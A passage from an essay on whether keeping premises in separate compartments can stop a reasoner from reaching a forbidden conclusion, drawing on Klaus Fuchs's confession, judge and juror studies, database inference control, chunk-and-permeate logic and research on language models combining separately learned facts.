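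So the argument is compatible with deliberate separation. It shows that blocking one particular inference, however the premises come up, requires a mechanism that uses a good deal of knowledge. A person can manage with less knowledge if she is willing to block more inferences than she needs to, or to draw the unwanted conclusion when her circumstances change.

### Klaus Fuchs's two compartments

The physicist Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who became a British citizen, worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos and passed information about it to the Soviet Union. On 27 January 1950, he dictated a confession to William Skardon, who was questioning him for MI5, the British security service. In it he said, "I used my Marxist philosophy to establish in my mind two separate compartments," as quoted in History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs*.

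In one compartment he let himself make friends, help people, and be the kind of man he wanted to be. He said he could be at ease with others because the other compartment "would step in if I approached the danger point", and that he could forget it and still rely on it. Looking back, he called this "controlled schizophrenia", using the word in its popular sense of a split mind, not the illness.

This comes close to the first step of the guard argument. If the second compartment could step in at the danger point, it must have had access to his conversations with friends and to his knowledge of which remarks would expose him. So by his own account, at least one compartment had access to both sides of his life. His knowledge of physics wasn't divided either, since he needed what he learned from his colleagues to report it.

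Fuchs was also mainly keeping a secret from other people, which any competent spy must do. He did not say that he believed he was a spy in one compartment and believed he was not in the other. Time's *East Germany Return of the Traitor* gives the best evidence that he also kept his own beliefs apart, reporting that he had not felt he was betraying his friends or his adopted country. He knew what he was giving away and that they trusted him, so perhaps he failed to draw the obvious conclusion that he was betraying them. But he may have drawn it and not felt guilty, or thought that his loyalty to communism justified the betrayal.

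Fuchs's separation between his spying and his ordinary life did not last either. In an extract published in the National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he said that after the war he became concerned about what he was passing on and began to hold some of it back, in a process that "went up and down with my inner struggles". He also spoke of his respect for the English people he had met since moving to Harwell, the British atomic research centre. By then, his ordinary life seems to have been affecting his spying.

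We should be careful with a spy's description of his own mind, especially one he gives to an interrogator. According to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*, Fuchs denied the charge in December 1949, and the confession he made a month later was lengthy but "somewhat partial". Claiming a divided mind also sounds better than admitting to years of deliberate lying. The judge who sentenced him seems to have accepted something like that claim. *The Man Who Stole the H-Bomb*, a newspaper feature, reports that the judge told Fuchs he had fallen into "the depths of self-deception". The confession shows how Fuchs understood himself, but we can't tell from it whether his beliefs were really fragmented.

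### Judges who have seen too much

Courts routinely ask people to set aside things they know. A judge may hear a confession, rule that the police obtained it unlawfully, and then have to decide whether the defendant is guilty as if the confession did not exist. In 1927, the legal scholars John Maguire and Charles Epstein doubted that anyone could do this, because "nature does not furnish a jurist's brain with thought-tight compartments". Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, tested this on 265 sitting judges at five conferences.

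The judges read descriptions of cases and decided them. One group read only the admissible facts, and the other also read something they had to disregard. In most of the cases, the judges first ruled on whether the extra information was admissible, and for those cases the table counts only the judges who excluded it. In the settlement cases, they read a reminder that it was inadmissible. In the search case, they had to ignore what the police found when judging whether there had been good enough grounds to search.

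| Information to disregard | Decision | Judges who did not see it | Judges who saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plaintiff had offered to settle for $175,000 | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| The plaintiff had demanded $10 million to settle | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| The plaintiff had told his lawyer something that ruined his case | Found for the plaintiff | 56% | 29% |
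| The alleged victim's sexual history | Convicted of sexual assault | 49% | 20% |
| The plaintiff's old convictions for fraud | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts that prosecutors had promised not to use | Average sentence | 78 months | 86 months |
| A search had turned up drugs and a murder weapon | Found grounds to search | 24% | 28% |
| The defendant had confessed after the police refused him a lawyer | Convicted of robbery | 18% | 21% |

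The first four effects are large. The fifth could be due to chance, and the sixth rests on only 25 judges, though all 12 who had not seen the extra facts gave the minimum sentence, compared with 6 of the 13 who had. The last two differences are small and may not be real. But a modest influence could have gone undetected in the search case, which had only about a one in five chance of detecting a true difference of ten percentage points.

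Comparing only judges who excluded the evidence is a problem because they may differ from those who would have admitted it. In the sexual assault case, 35 of 48 judges, or 73 per cent, excluded the victim's history. Suppose that every judge who would have admitted the history would have convicted without it. Out of 100 judges, those 27 would supply 27 of the expected 49 convictions, leaving 22 among the other 73, or 30 per cent. Only 20 per cent of the judges who excluded the history convicted. With so few judges, the remaining gap could be chance, but narrowing it this far took an extreme assumption, so selection probably doesn't explain much of the result.

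The judges may have been able to disregard the information but chosen not to, for instance because they thought it unjust to convict someone they believed innocent. Wistrich and colleagues think this explanation fits the settlement cases poorly. No obvious sense of justice would lead judges to cut a man's damages for losing his arm by more than half because he had once been willing to settle cheaply. They attribute that result to anchoring, in which a number that people have recently heard pulls their own estimates towards it. Anchoring can affect people without their noticing, so someone who watches only for forbidden thoughts would miss it.

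The confession is the most interesting exception. It contained details that only the robber could have known, and the admissible evidence left plenty of room to convict. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that the judges may have known the confession was influencing them and demanded more certainty before convicting. If so, they combined the confession with the other evidence instead of keeping it separate, concluded that the man was guilty, and acquitted him anyway. In Stalnaker's terms, they would have accepted for the purpose of the trial something they did not believe. We can't tell whether they did this or really kept the confession separate, because nobody asked them how likely they thought it was that he had committed the robbery.

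A judge who compensates like this has to estimate how far the evidence has moved her, and she can easily correct too much or too little. Trying not to think of the evidence at all may be worse. In a 1987 experiment by the psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues, students who were trying not to think of a white bear thought of one more than once a minute. When they no longer had to avoid the thought, they had it more often than students who had not suppressed it. Wegner's explanation, which is close to the second step of the guard argument, is that a person has to keep a thought available for comparison to check that she isn't thinking it. But his experiment concerned a single thought rather than a conclusion from two premises, and a thought can come to mind without the person relying on it.

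### Jurors and the reasons they hear

Far more experiments have used mock jurors, who read or watch an invented trial. Steblay and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. They found that inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts in the expected direction, and that a judge's instruction to ignore it did not remove the effect. They call the remaining effect small but "quite robust", in a passage quoted in *Brain Lessons Limiting Instructions* (2025).

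Instructions can have a small average effect and still work in some cases. Sklansky (2013), in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*, lists 33 studies in which such instructions succeeded, failed or backfired, and notes that researchers have replicated almost none of the specific results. In one early study from Chicago, jurors told to ignore the fact that a driver was insured awarded more against him. In a 1994 study, jurors who deliberated together seemed to disregard inadmissible police testimony completely, while those who decided alone did so only partly. Sklansky concludes that the instructions probably work, but imperfectly, and better in some circumstances than in others.

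How well jurors ignore evidence seems to depend on the reason the judge gives. In a 1997 experiment by Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers, jurors ignored a wiretap when they learned it was unreliable, but did so less consistently when they learned the police had obtained it illegally. Another 1997 study found that jurors could ignore evidence if they had reason to suspect the motives of whoever introduced it. Steblay and colleagues found that instructions to ignore evidence against a defendant worked less well when the judge gave no reason or said the evidence was illegally obtained.

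These successes are weak evidence that people can keep beliefs apart. A juror who learns that a wiretap is unreliable has a reason to stop believing what it seemed to show, so she doesn't need to separate it from her other beliefs. A wiretap ruled out because it was illegal is a better test, because the recording may still be accurate. Jurors have more trouble in this case, where they have to decide as if they didn't believe what they heard, even though they still do.

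More recently, Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, tested four ways to help jurors disregard such evidence: arousing suspicion about why it came up, giving a substantive reason to ignore it, having jurors commit to ignoring it, and asking them to advise future jurors on how to do so. In their first study, they tested every combination and found that the four worked best together. In the second, jurors in a fictional murder trial who received all four convicted less often than those who heard only the judge's instruction. The suspicion and the reason may have worked by making jurors doubt the evidence, while the commitment and the advice were more like a rule that people adopt in advance. Because the second study combined all four, the lower conviction rate doesn't show that jurors kept one belief apart from their others. The aim should be to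 match the conviction rate of jurors who never heard the evidence, since a lower rate would mean that jurors had overcorrected.

Some jurors fail to follow a judge's instruction simply because they don't remember it. In *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory* (2024), a judge's warning about misinformation had no effect on memory errors or decisions, but a quarter of the participants said they didn't remember receiving it. Those participants are unlikely to have tried to follow the warning and found that they couldn't.

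Wistrich and colleagues recommend that courts rely less on this mental effort and more on dividing the work. One judge could supervise settlement talks while another tries the case. In a jury trial, the judge can examine disputed evidence while the jurors are out of the room. The person acting as guard then knows exactly what to keep out, as the guard argument requires, while someone else remains ignorant of it. The drawback is that a second person has to learn the case. In the study, one judge who had heard the plaintiff's privileged conversation added a box labeled "recuse self" to the questionnaire and ticked it.

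## Could separated premises stop a capable reasoner from reaching a forbidden conclusion?

Courts can divide the work of deciding a case because they have several people to do it. It is less clear whether a division within a single mind could keep it from reaching a forbidden conclusion, one that the reasoner or its designer has decided it should not reach.

The example of judges and jurors doesn't settle the question, because they can miss a conclusion through tiredness or haste, even when its premises are in the same compartment. We therefore assume a capable reasoner that draws every conclusion available inside a compartment. Bjerring and Tang called this ability local omniscience and objected that Stalnaker's theory attributes it to ordinary people. We assume it only to make the problem precise.

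Under the assumption, separation keeps a capable reasoner from a conclusion if and only if no compartment contains a minimal premise set for it, meaning a set of premises that implies the conclusion but no longer does so if any one of them is removed. A compartment that contains such a set implies the conclusion, because adding premises to a valid deduction leaves it valid. Conversely, if a compartment with a finite number of premises implies the conclusion, we can go through the premises one at a time and discard each one that the implication doesn't need. The premises that remain are a minimal premise set within that compartment.

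### The editor who keeps the records

An invented example shows how the test works. Ines edits a scientific society's journal and also keeps the society's records. She should judge papers without knowing who wrote them. A paper by Novak arrives, so the forbidden conclusion *C* is that Novak wrote it. Every paper has a single author, who submits it personally. Ines has four relevant facts:

- *a*: The author of this paper works at the Lund laboratory.
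- *b*: The author of this paper is a botanist.
- *c*: Novak is the only botanist at the Lund laboratory.
- *d*: Novak is the only person at the Lund laboratory who submitted a paper.

*C* follows from {*a*, *b*, *c*} and also from {*a*, *d*}, and both sets are minimal. Suppose Ines has a paper compartment {*a*, *b*} and a records compartment {*c*, *d*}. Neither compartment lets her reach *C*. In the paper compartment, she can conclude that a botanist at Lund wrote the paper, but not which one. In the records compartment, she knows a good deal about Novak but nothing about who wrote this paper.

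She then learns *e*, that Novak is the only botanist who submitted a paper. Together with *b*, this implies *C*. If she files *e* in the paper compartment, perhaps because *b* and *e* both concern botanists, she will conclude that Novak is the author. If she files it in the records compartment, the separation still keeps her from reaching *C*, since *c*, *d* and *e* contain no information about who wrote this paper.

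### How many compartments would it take?

Splitting premises between two compartments does not always block a conclusion. Suppose a capable reasoner must not work out where a hut is, but has compass bearings to it from three hilltops, no two of which are in line with the hut. Any two bearings determine the hut's position, because the lines cross there. One of the two compartments must contain at least two bearings, so the reasoner will find the hut. Three compartments with one bearing in each would prevent this.

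More generally, if any *k* out of *n* premises are enough for a conclusion, each compartment can hold at most *k* − 1 of them, so we need at least *n*/(*k* − 1) compartments, rounded up. If any three of ten premises are enough, we need five compartments, and if any two are enough, we need ten. If a single premise is enough, no number of compartments can block the conclusion. For example, when Novak's name is on the title page, any compartment that contains the title page has enough to reach the conclusion.

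Evidence often makes a conclusion likely without implying it, which makes separation harder still. Suppose Ines starts out 1 per cent confident that Novak wrote the paper, so the odds are 1 to 99. She has nine independent clues, such as a favourite phrase or an unusual method, and each multiplies the odds by 10. One clue makes her about 9 per cent confident, two about 50 per cent, and three about 91 per cent. If she treats 90 per cent as enough to conclude that Novak is the author, any three clues suffice, so each compartment can hold at most two and the nine clues need five compartments. But even two clues make her think Novak is about as likely as not to be the author, which could easily affect her judgement of the paper.

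### Who decides where the boundary goes?

Someone has to know the minimal premise sets to keep their premises apart reliably. As in the guard argument, if Ines knows that *a* and *d* imply that Novak wrote the paper, and that both are true, she already has the forbidden conclusion. An outsider, such as the society's secretary, can know the sets without harm and decide which facts Ines sees in which job.

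The outsider must then find every way Ines could reach the conclusion. Suppose the secretary notices that *a*, *b* and *c* imply *C* but overlooks the shorter route from *a* and *d*. There are seven ways to divide four facts between two compartments without leaving either empty. Six of them avoid putting *a*, *b* and *c* all together, but three of those six put *a* and *d* together. A secretary who chose one of the six at random would have an even chance of failing. The problem is worse with a more capable reasoner, because it can find longer and less obvious derivations than the person who designed its compartments.

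The outsider could avoid this search by separating whole topics, so that nothing about submitted papers shares a compartment with anything about members. This needs much less foresight, but it also blocks many conclusions besides the forbidden one, and Ines may need them.

For instance, she must not ask one of the author's colleagues to referee the paper. Suppose the records show that Lindqvist works at the Lund laboratory. Together with *a*, this implies that Lindqvist is the author's colleague, but the two facts are in different compartments. Ines could copy Lindqvist's workplace into the paper compartment without revealing who wrote the paper, but she could not copy a full staff list that gave each person's field, because it would show that Novak is the only botanist at Lund.

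Counting pairs of facts gives a rough idea of how much is lost. A hundred facts form 4,950 pairs. Two compartments of fifty facts separate 2,500 of those pairs, or about half, and ten compartments of ten facts separate 4,500, or about 91 per cent. Most pairs imply nothing interesting, but a designer can't tell in advance which will matter.

### Shared facts, new facts and awkward questions

Of Ines's first four facts, only *b* can safely be in both compartments. Copying *a* into the records compartment would put it with *d*, copying *d* into the paper compartment would put it with *a*, and copying *c* into the paper compartment would put it with *a* and *b*. But if she has put *b* in both compartments, there is nowhere safe to file *e* when it arrives, because *b* and *e* together imply that Novak wrote the paper. An arrangement that was set up correctly can therefore become unsafe when a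 new fact arrives.

New evidence also has to reach the right compartment every time. Egan used uneven updating to explain how people's beliefs become fragmented, but for that purpose it did not matter much which fragment missed an update. It matters a great deal here, because a fact put in the wrong compartment can complete a minimal premise set. Even if this happens with only one new fact in a thousand, the chance of avoiding it through a thousand new facts is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

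A fact can be filed safely only if something checks what it would imply in each compartment. If Ines checks *e* herself by adding it to the paper compartment and seeing what follows, she finds out that Novak wrote the paper. The secretary can check for her, but only by keeping up with everything Ines learns, including what she hears at lunch.

Questions cause a similar problem. In Elga and Rayo's terms, Ines needs an access table with one row for judging papers and another for answering questions about members. Then someone asks an ordinary question, whether the author of this paper has paid the annual subscription. She can't answer it without working out who the author is. Either she uses both compartments and the separation fails, or she can't do part of her job.

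She can also ask herself such questions. Elga and Rayo point out that, as database designers know, making information easy to reach for one purpose often makes it harder to reach for another. But a hacker with a phone number can still find out whose it is by reading every page of an ordinary telephone book. Inconvenience can keep a busy person from reaching a conclusion, but it won't stop a reasoner that can read every page with almost no effort. Such a reasoner also often has good reasons to integrate what it knows.

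### Databases that answer only some questions

Database designers face a version of this problem, which they call inference control. They want to answer useful questions without letting anyone deduce a confidential fact from the answers. This is hard because each answer may be harmless by itself.

Suppose a salary database gives only totals for groups of at least five people. The twelve people at the Lund laboratory earn €600,000 in total, and the eleven who are not botanists earn €545,000. The database allows both queries, but subtracting one total from the other shows that Novak, the only botanist, earns €55,000. In 1979, the computer scientists Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz described this general technique, in which a questioner pads a forbidden group with other people and then subtracts them. They called the padding a "tracker".

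A stricter database could require that each group have at least ten members and that no two groups share more than two. To find Novak's salary by adding and subtracting totals, a questioner needs the total for a group that includes her and must then cancel out the salaries of at least nine other members. Each further total can cover at most two of those nine, so the questioner needs at least five more totals, six in all.

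This result shows that such restrictions make the minimal premise sets larger, so the questioner has to collect more answers, but some set of permitted answers may still reveal the salary. To prevent this, the database has to keep track of what each person has already asked, and even then two people can pool their answers.

Refusing to answer can give a secret away too. If a database refuses to say whether Novak earns more than €50,000 only when she does, anyone who is refused can infer that she does. So the database must refuse whatever the answer is. Similarly, if Ines found that she could look up the staff of every laboratory except the one where this author works, the gap would be a clue. Hiding a conclusion may mean hiding harmless facts as well, so that nothing stands out.

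Inference control has one great advantage over anything Ines could do by herself. The database contains all the salaries but the questioner doesn't have them all, so whatever applies the restrictions can have access to the secret without defeating their purpose.

### A quantity that is and is not zero

The best case for deliberately separating premises comes from mathematics. In *Chunk and permeate, a paraconsistent inference strategy. Part I* (2004), the logicians Bryson Brown and Graham Priest describe a way to reason from assumptions that contradict each other. The reasoner divides the assumptions into consistent chunks, draws conclusions within each chunk, and lets only certain conclusions pass, or "permeate", from one chunk to another.

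They apply this to the early calculus, whose users worked with infinitesimals, quantities smaller than any ordinary number. They treated an infinitesimal *dx* as non-zero when they divided by it, and as zero once they had finished. For example, the derivative of *x*² tells us how fast *x*² grows as *x* increases. In one chunk, *dx* is not zero, so we can divide by it:

((*x* + *dx*)² − *x*²)/*dx* = (2*x*·*dx* + *dx*²)/*dx* = 2*x* + *dx*.

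We now pass just one result to the other chunk, that the derivative is 2*x* + *dx*. In that chunk *dx* is zero, so the derivative is 2*x*, which is correct. When *x* is 3, for instance, *x*² is growing six times as fast as *x*.

If we combine both assumptions, we can prove absurdities. Since *dx* is zero, 1 × *dx* = 2 × *dx*, and since *dx* is not zero, we can divide both sides by it to get 1 = 2. Neither chunk allows this proof, because the chunk that lets us divide by *dx* does not contain the claim that *dx* is zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* calls classical logic "explosive" because any statement follows from a contradiction, and calls logics without this feature paraconsistent. Chunk and permeate can still use classical logic inside each chunk, because no chunk contains the contradiction.

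The rule about what may pass has to exclude the equation *dx*/*dx* = 1 as well as the statement that *dx* is not zero. In the chunk where *dx* is zero, the equation becomes 0/0 = 1. If the usual rules for fractions apply, doubling both sides gives (2 × 0)/0 = 2, and since 2 × 0 is 0, we again get 1 = 2.

Benito Monsalvo (2017), in *Localism in Logic*, sets out the general procedure. Each chunk has its own axioms, and may even have its own logic. For each pair of chunks, a filter specifies which sentences may pass from one to the other. At every stage, the reasoner does two things:

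1. Work out everything that follows from the axioms that each chunk has so far.
2. Add to each chunk's axioms whatever the filters let through from the others.

The reasoner repeats these steps as often as necessary, and the result is whatever ends up in the chosen output chunk. The derivative example needs only one passage between chunks. A filter can also let nearly everything through, as in *Note on paraconsistency and reasoning about fractions* (2014), which applies the method to an inconsistent set of equations and lets all but two of the axioms in one chunk pass to the other.

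This seriously challenges the idea that separation can't restrain a capable reasoner. Each chunk contains everything that follows from its axioms, so the reasoner is as capable as our assumption requires. She also knows what she is doing. And because useful results can pass between chunks, she loses much less than if they were isolated. Ines could likewise let Lindqvist's workplace into the paper compartment while keeping everyone's field out.

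A sentence *m* can safely enter a compartment if and only if the compartment does not already imply "if *m*, then *C*". The paper compartment contains *a*, which implies "if *d*, then Novak wrote the paper", so *d* must stay out. But someone who applies this test to *d*, and knows that *d* is true, can already infer that Novak wrote the paper.

### What the mathematician can see

Chunk and permeate keeps 1 = 2 out of the output, but it doesn't stop the mathematician from seeing that the two assumptions together would imply it. She chose the filter either because she saw this or because somebody taught her a rule of thumb that has the same effect.

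Priest has shown how to write the whole procedure as a single "hyper-theory". As Benito Monsalvo explains, the hyper-theory contains statements about what each chunk proves. For the derivative, it would include both "one chunk proves that *dx* is not zero" and "the other chunk proves that *dx* is zero". These statements are consistent, just as it is consistent to report that two witnesses disagree. The hyper-theory has a rule that lets us assert whatever the output chunk proves, but no such rule for the other chunks.

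The missing rule does no harm in the calculus, because nobody has to believe that *dx* really is both zero and not zero. But Ines has good reason to believe everything in both of her compartments. If she describes them in a hyper-theory, she can see that the paper compartment proves *a* and the records compartment proves *d*. She then needs only to trust her own records to conclude that Novak wrote the paper. To stop her, we would have to make her doubt one of the facts or keep her from looking at both compartments at once.

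The conclusion that the method blocks in the calculus is also false, so the mathematician loses nothing without it. She would reject 1 = 2 however she came across it. But Novak did write the paper, so a careful reasoner who comes across a proof of this has no reason to reject it.

Some logicians doubt that chunk and permeate gives us a good reason to believe even the conclusions it lets through. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inconsistent Mathematics* objects that anyone who believes such a conclusion should believe all the premises equally, so we should eventually expect an argument that uses them all together. It concludes that the method may help us discover results but not justify them.

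Three logicians who used chunk and permeate to reconstruct the physicist Paul Dirac's reasoning about his delta function also disagreed over the objection (Mortensen, Priest and Benham 2014). This "function" is zero everywhere except at one point, yet the area under it is 1, which is impossible for an ordinary function. In a note to the paper, Mortensen disagrees with Brown and Priest. He says that isolating the premises amounts to "something less than full agreement" with them, and regards the method as a useful heuristic more than a rigorous technique of proof. He adds that it took 30 years for Laurent Schwartz's theory of distributions to provide an apparently consistent treatment of the delta function.

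The calculus also has a consistent treatment. In non-standard analysis, *dx* stays non-zero throughout, and the derivative is the "standard part" of 2*x* + *dx*, the ordinary number infinitely close to it, which is 2*x*. This step closely matches the change of chunks, as the encyclopedia notes. Mortensen's objection therefore seems right about what the final justification should look like, but it doesn't show that earlier mathematicians, who got correct answers and avoided the absurd ones, were wrong to rely on the separation while they had nothing better.

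### Not drawn and not known

Chunk and permeate ensures that a reasoner never asserts the blocked conclusion or acts on it, but she may still know it. Similarly, the judges who heard an unlawfully obtained confession may have acquitted a man they believed to be guilty.

The logic of Egré and colleagues helps separate the two. Suppose Ines has a reason *r* to believe that a botanist at Lund wrote the paper, and a reason *s* to believe that if a botanist at Lund wrote it, Novak did. The combined reason *s*·*r* supports the conclusion that Novak wrote it, but having a reason is not enough for belief. If she also accepts the combined reason, which means believing it is adequate, she believes everything it supports.

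Their axioms don't require someone who accepts *r* and *s* to accept *s*·*r*. So the logic allows Ines to hold both beliefs, have a reason that supports the forbidden conclusion, and still not believe it. This may describe her accurately before she puts the two together. Once she has done so, she has no obvious ground for accepting both reasons but not their combination. The mathematician does have a ground, because she knows that her two assumptions conflict.

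How much this matters depends on why the conclusion is forbidden. If the society only wants Ines to treat Novak's paper fairly, it could allow her to know who wrote it but require her to judge it by fixed criteria, with someone checking her decisions. She would then know the conclusion but not use it. If the society has promised authors that editors won't find out who they are, such a rule is useless, because the promise is broken before the rule applies. The rule also doesn't stop clues from affecting her judgement without her noticing, as the numbers in the settlement cases seem to have affected judges.

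### A divided machine

Very few writers seem to have directly discussed dividing an artificial reasoner's beliefs to keep it from reaching a true conclusion. The closest discussion in this literature is about containing inconsistencies instead. Lewis mentions that the logician Nuel Belnap considered how to do this in the data bank of a question-answering computer. If one source reports that a sentence is true and another reports that it is false, the computer should not then answer "yes" to every question.

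The logic that Lewis associates with Belnap lets a sentence be true, false, both or neither. An inference is valid if its conclusion is at least true whenever all its premises are. Suppose *A* is both true and false, while *B* is only false. "*A* and not *A*" is then also both true and false, but *B* is not true, so the contradiction does not imply *B*. The computer can keep everything in one store because the logic restricts which inferences it may make.

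This wouldn't help to hide an author's name. The facts about Novak are consistent, and the logic weakens inferences whatever their subject, so it can't single out one unwanted conclusion. Lewis's own remedy, fragmentation, also limits the trouble from errors that don't cause a contradiction, though he allowed that some inconsistencies may be impossible to contain. He did not claim that fragmentation could hide what follows from good information.

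A designer could meet some of the conditions more easily in a machine than in Ines. The designer could decide what goes into each compartment, which questions open it, and what it may pass on, and could keep the reasons for these decisions out of the machine. If no question ever opened both compartments and nothing passed between them, the result would be much like two separate reasoners, one that knew about papers and one that knew about members. The designer would still have to find the dangerous combinations first, and might want a capable reasoner because it can find combinations the designer cannot.

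## Do language models combine facts that they learned separately?

Researchers can control much of what a language model learns. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting one word after another, a skill it acquires from an enormous collection of documents. Researchers can then train it further on their own documents, which is called fine-tuning. If they invent two premises and put them in different documents, they know the two never appeared together in the model's training, and they can test whether it draws the conclusion. Psychologists who teach people two facts in separate episodes have less control, because they can't control what their subjects think about in between.

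### A city known only by its distances

Deleting every document that contains a fact is one way to keep a model from learning it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could still work out such a fact from hints in other documents. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to give the distances and directions between known cities and an unknown place with a name like "City 50337", which was 16,900 km from Sydney. City 50337 was Paris, but none of the fine-tuning documents contained that fact.

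One distance puts the place somewhere on a circle around the known city. A second usually narrows it to the two points where the circles cross, and a third usually picks out one of them, so about three distances form a minimal premise set. But Treutlein and colleagues also added small errors to the distances and used only known cities at least 2,000 km away. After training on about 5,000 examples for each of five unknown places, the models named the right city 56 per cent of the time without writing out any reasoning. Given a choice between the local food and foods from neighbouring countries, they assigned a 57 per cent probability to the right one.

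The models probably reached the conclusion during training, before anyone asked for it. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the documents into the prompt, the text a model receives along with a question, GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities.

The models did worse when they had to combine two things they had inferred. In another task, they learned arithmetic functions from examples of inputs and outputs, and could define most of the simple ones. But when they had to apply one function to the result of another, they beat the baseline by only 6 per cent. The shared label "City 50337" may have helped to connect the documents about Paris. In a task without such labels, the models did better than the baseline but still poorly. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

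Later experiments found that training a model in one narrow setting can affect its behaviour everywhere. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds, and it began to act as if it were from the nineteenth century in general. The firefighters who predicted the same fire differently depending on who lit it showed almost the opposite pattern.

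### Two facts and one question

Some questions take two steps to answer. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model has to identify Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked inside models for signs of both steps. For some kinds of question, they found the two-step route in more than 80 per cent of prompts. On average, though, the evidence was strong only for the first step, and larger models improved only at that step.

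A model can answer a question correctly without combining facts. For example, it might say that the United States hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born just because her name often appears near "United States" in its training data. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, therefore excluded questions whose first and last items (here, Johansson and the United States) might have appeared together in training.

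Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the problem by inventing facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on 693 such pairs of facts in many wordings. For 450 of the pairs, the training also included two-step questions and answers, so that the models could learn to answer questions of this kind. The test questions, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", came from the other 243 pairs.

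The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly. They did well on the test questions when they could write out the steps, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. Balesni and colleagues then changed how one of the models, Llama 3 8B, received the facts.

| How the model received the two facts | Two-step questions answered at once |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | No better than chance |
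| Both invented, in the same training document | Better than chance |
| Both invented, in the prompt | Better than chance |
| One invented, one real and known from its original training | About 20% correct |

In the last case, the model recalled more than 99 per cent of the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones. If it had always combined the facts it could recall, it would have answered roughly 64 per cent of the questions correctly, but it answered less than a third of that number.

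The first two rows are good evidence that separation matters, because the facts were the same and forgetting can't explain the failure. But they don't show that the model reasoned better when the facts shared a document. Balesni and colleagues point out that the model could have learned a direct link from Russ to Showing instead.

### Where the two steps fail to join

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, passes text through its layers in a fixed order. If it identifies Russ's wife in a late layer but stores her birthplace in an early one, it finds her too late to look up the birthplace. Balesni and colleagues tested this explanation by training the first facts into earlier layers and the second facts into later ones, but the model still failed to combine them. They suspect instead that training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches a model to produce "Hay" as an answer, in a form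 it can't use to start another look-up.

Two studies from 2026 support something like this. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch on artificial facts. It learned every fact on its own, and some also within two-step examples. On new questions, it combined two facts reliably if it had practised the second within two-step examples, but failed if it had only learned the second on its own. The first fact didn't need such practice. According to Zhang and colleagues, training on single facts teaches the upper layers to put an answer into words, not to look up another fact. When they ran the text through the same layers twice, so that the result of the first step returned to the layers that look up facts, the model could combine facts whether or not it had practised them in two-step examples.

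In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on changed facts, such as that a certain person is now a citizen of Japan. The models could repeat 97 to 100 per cent of the new facts, but they correctly answered only about 30 per cent of questions that required using a new fact as the first of two steps, such as "Who is the head of state of the country she is a citizen of?" They often named the head of state of her old country. When the corresponding questions relied on the original facts, the models answered a little over half correctly.

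Shi then replaced the internal state that represented "the country she is a citizen of" with the state that the original model produces when it reads "Japan". In one model, this alone raised accuracy from 21–28 per cent to about 55 per cent, so the second step had already been working. Training the models to store new facts in that form raised accuracy to 62–71 per cent, without any practice on two-step questions. This weakens the case for using such failures as a barrier, because a modest change in training removed much of the problem. The models were small, though, and larger ones may fail for other reasons.

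### Writing out the steps

A model can combine facts it learned separately by writing out the intermediate steps. Once it has written "Russ is married to Hay", that text is available when it predicts the next word, so it only has to recall where Hay was born. Splitting the premises across separate documents therefore does little to keep a model from reaching a conclusion if it can write as it works.

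Writing out reasoning steps also helps when a model doesn't need to combine separately learned facts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares immediate answers with written reasoning on 25 tasks. Written reasoning raised the average accuracy of two small models by 23 and 25 percentage points, although one of them got worse at recommending films. That same model's accuracy on school arithmetic problems rose from 9 to 85 per cent. These problems contain all their premises, so the gain comes from carrying out the derivation, not from finding a missing fact.

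Models that answer immediately can fail to combine two premises even when both are in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the prompt gives three people's birth years and says that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. The model is then asked when one of the second group was born. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion words and word fragments, got about 50 per cent right, compared with a third for guessing. Most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt contained a few hundred words of background text. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, likewise found that models which can infer that Socrates is mortal tend to guess when the prompt contains distracting premises.

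The most capable models now do far better without writing out any steps first. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that the best models of its time could reliably follow a chain of five or six look-ups. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, telling both to answer immediately. One prompt asked for a chemical element. To find it, a model has to identify the longest river through Albert Einstein's birthplace, the farthest-downstream national capital on that river, the inventor that the capital's airport is named after, and the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. Shorter versions of the question start further along this chain.

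| Where the chain starts | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
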